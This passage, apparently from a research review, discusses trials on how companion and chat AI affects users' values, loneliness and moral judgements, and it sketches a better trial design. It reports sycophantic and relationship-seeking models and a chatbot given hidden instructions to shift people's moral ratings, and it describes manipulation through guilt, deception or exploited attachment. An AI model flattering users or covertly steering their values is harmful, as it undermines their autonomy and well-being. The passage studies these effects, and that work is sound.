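Guingrich and Graziano used a stricter comparison in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups used words on a screen every day, so a difference between them would suggest an effect of Replika's social side.

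*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, analyses 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 of the Replika users in this trial. The author applied 28 codes to what users wrote and 16 to what Replika wrote, and compared these with participants' own reports. How much people liked Replika did not correlate with their well-being. Users who praised Replika or described it as close to them tended to like it more. Worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness were associated with a largely different set of codes, which marked signs of distress.

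This is weaker evidence than the number of turns suggests, because only 52 people wrote them. Even if the correlation in the sample were zero, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.27. With 44 codes and the usual 5% threshold, about two codes would appear linked to any given outcome by chance. Random assignment doesn't help here, since it determined who got Replika but not who liked it.

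Still, the result is consistent with the study by Sharma and colleagues, in which Claude users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. If Ana says she loves talking to her chatbot, a researcher still can't tell whether she is doing well or whether she endorses how it has influenced her.

### Varying how warm or flattering a model is

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a model's warmth much as a drug trial varies a dose. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that made it more relationship-seeking, and added some multiple of it as the model wrote:

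steered activity = original activity + λ*v*

Here *v* is the direction and λ is the dose. At λ = −1 the model was cold and formal, and at λ = 1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses and had them talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session.

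In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions as 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future. They also felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, and their emotional and social health was no better.

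So people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues saw this pattern in 23% of participants. They estimate that using a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one raises that share by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. Attachment and the desire for future companionship peaked at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so ordinary products may not be far from the peak.

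Using a relationship-seeking version for a month also made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, while a single session had no detectable effect. Manoli and colleagues could not tell whether people's views of their own chatbot spread to AI in general, but this trial is good evidence that beliefs, at least, can do so.

As Kirk and colleagues increased the model's relationship-seeking, it also became much more sycophantic in tests, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of the two traits.

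In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal situations in which they might be acting unwisely, for example by ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

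Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic version became more inclined to ask the AI for advice rather than friends or family, and the gap between the two sources of advice shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), though they spent about as much time with other people. Measuring only whether Ana still went to lunch could miss such an effect, because she might keep going but enjoy it less.

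These effects on preferences and satisfaction are small, and nobody knows whether they would grow over a year. The no-AI group filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly comparison can't show whether the neutral chatbot affected satisfaction too. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the sycophantic version's advice was more self-focused than the other versions'. Adding a value questionnaire would have helped show whether three weeks of such advice changed people's priorities.

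### Trials that measured values or moral judgements

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured value priorities, but in a single session of about half an hour. They asked 200 Americans to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether a man should move out when his family needs his money and help. After each dilemma, participants completed a different third of Schwartz's 57-item value questionnaire.

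Three-quarters of the participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing about it. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The main outcome, close to Ana's conflict, was the weight people gave to personal values, such as independence and achievement, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Rahman and colleagues, like Yun and colleagues, first subtracted each person's average rating from each of their ratings. If Ana rates independence 4.5 and tradition 5 in January, with an average of 4 across all values, her scores are 0.5 and 1. If she is in a generous mood in July and rates everything half a point higher, her scores stay the same.

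After the conversation, people shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who had only read the summary. Most of the shift was towards achievement and power rather than independence. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

This looks like a change in which values were on people's minds rather than in the values themselves. It still matters, because someone might make a big decision in that half hour. It also means a study of lasting change should not give people a value questionnaire right after a chat.

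*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a longer-lasting change. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and had a neutral chat for four others. Participants rated the cases again right afterwards, and 47 rated them a third time about two weeks later.

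When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 9, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings barely changed after neutral chats.

However, the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when someone's first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Regression to the mean would move extreme ratings in the same direction. It would have moved ratings less in the cases with neutral chats, which started at about 5.5 on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would have been more convincing.

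They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing for something, so it would have been better to ask participants whether they had noticed any influence.

The title refers to moral values, but participants rated the same cases each time. Someone might become more forgiving of one manager without caring less about fairness. To detect a change in values, researchers would need to ask about new cases that involve the same principle. Rahman and colleagues used new dilemmas, and the shift faded on those, though their models weren't set up to persuade anyone.

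### A trial that joins four kinds of evidence

None of these studies combines a long follow-up, random assignment and a direct measure of values. A better trial could build on the 24-week diary schedule described earlier, with the same pause and later follow-up. It would recruit adults who have never had an AI companion but are willing to try one, and randomly assign them to a moderately relationship-seeking companion, a more reserved version of the same model, or a daily word game.

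Both companions should stay within the range of products people already use. Staff should monitor participants for distress, and the study should have a rule for stopping early. Some people in the word-game group will download a companion anyway. The researchers should record this but still count them in their original group, because moving them would reintroduce self-selection.

The **value questionnaire** gives the main estimate. Everyone would complete it at the points set by the diary schedule, but never within a day of talking to a companion. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, is roughly:

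16 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. To detect a *d* of 0.2, about as large as the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found, a study needs 400 people in each group. Adjusting for each person's baseline score cuts this by about half, to 204, assuming scores before and after correlate at 0.7. If a third of participants drop out, each group needs to start with about 306 people, or 918 across three groups. Kirk and colleagues recruited more than twice as many, though for only four weeks.

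**Donated logs** would show what the companion wrote and when. Participants would agree at the start to share their logs and could remove passages. The researchers would keep a dated record of the system prompt, model version and stored memories. Coders who don't know anyone's questionnaire scores would look for influence that bypasses judgement, such as appeals to guilt, false claims or attempts to keep someone from asking a friend. They should also read some ordinary conversations in full. In *Confiding in AI*, an automated check based on OpenAI's rules for its models reliably caught bad responses in crises but almost never flagged sycophancy.

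**Diary prompts** would cover life outside the chats in all three groups, including the word-game group, which has no logs. As in the diary study, only a random half of each group would get them, to measure reactivity.

For the exit interviews, the researchers would choose people from every group whose values changed a lot, in either direction, or hardly changed, and would also invite some who dropped out. Interviewing people whose values changed a lot while playing word games would be especially useful, because it would show what such a change looks like without a companion. The interviewer would first ask for the person's own account, then go through dated excerpts from the chats with them and ask again.

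It would also help to ask people at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome and which would worry them. If Ana's answer in July differs from the one she gave in January, the interviewer shouldn't hold her to the earlier one, but they could discuss the difference.

### Which results would count as manipulation, endorsed change or no effect

The researchers should decide how to interpret the results before they see them. They might use these rules:

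| Conclusion | Value questionnaire | Logs | Interviews and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Values change more with a companion than with word games | Guilt, deception or exploited attachment comes before the change and bears on it | People connect the change to that pressure, whether or not they now approve of it |
| Endorsed change | Values change more with a companion than with word games | The companion gives facts, reasons or open questions, and accepts disagreement | People still endorse the change after reading the excerpts, and again six months later |
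| No effect | The average change and the spread of changes are similar in all groups, and the estimates are precise | Any content, including failed attempts at manipulation | People in every group describe similar changes |

Approval can't rule out manipulation, because manipulation depends on how the influence worked. The later questions about endorsement still matter, because someone who approves in week 24 may feel differently after, for example, a lonely Christmas. For much the same reason, BITE has people rate advice again once they know its consequences.

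Comparing the two companions would strengthen a finding of manipulation. If the relationship-seeking version made people feel guilty much more often and also changed their values more, guilt would be a plausible cause but not a certain one, because the two versions would also differ in other ways. A further trial could use the same warm companion with and without the guilt-inducing behavior, though an ethics board might reasonably allow researchers only to remove that behavior from a product that already has it.

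Researchers need more than a statistically non-significant result to conclude that there was no effect. Suppose they decide in advance that a difference of less than 0.15 points is too small to matter. An estimate with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.08 would then count as no effect on average, while an interval from −0.3 to 0.4 would be inconclusive. They also need to compare the spread of scores, because opposite changes in different users can cancel out in an average.

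Some results will not fit any of the rows. For example, people might change their minds after honest arguments and later regret it, which is neither manipulation nor a change they endorse. If people's values changed but their logs contained nothing relevant, the researchers should report an effect with an unknown mechanism.

The trial would estimate an average effect, but the effect on Ana would be less certain. Suppose companion users moved 0.25 points further towards independence on average than the word-game group, and Ana moved 0.9 points. She might have moved as far with word games, since she was also working late on Saturdays. To learn more about her case, the interviewer would have to go back to her chats and her brother.
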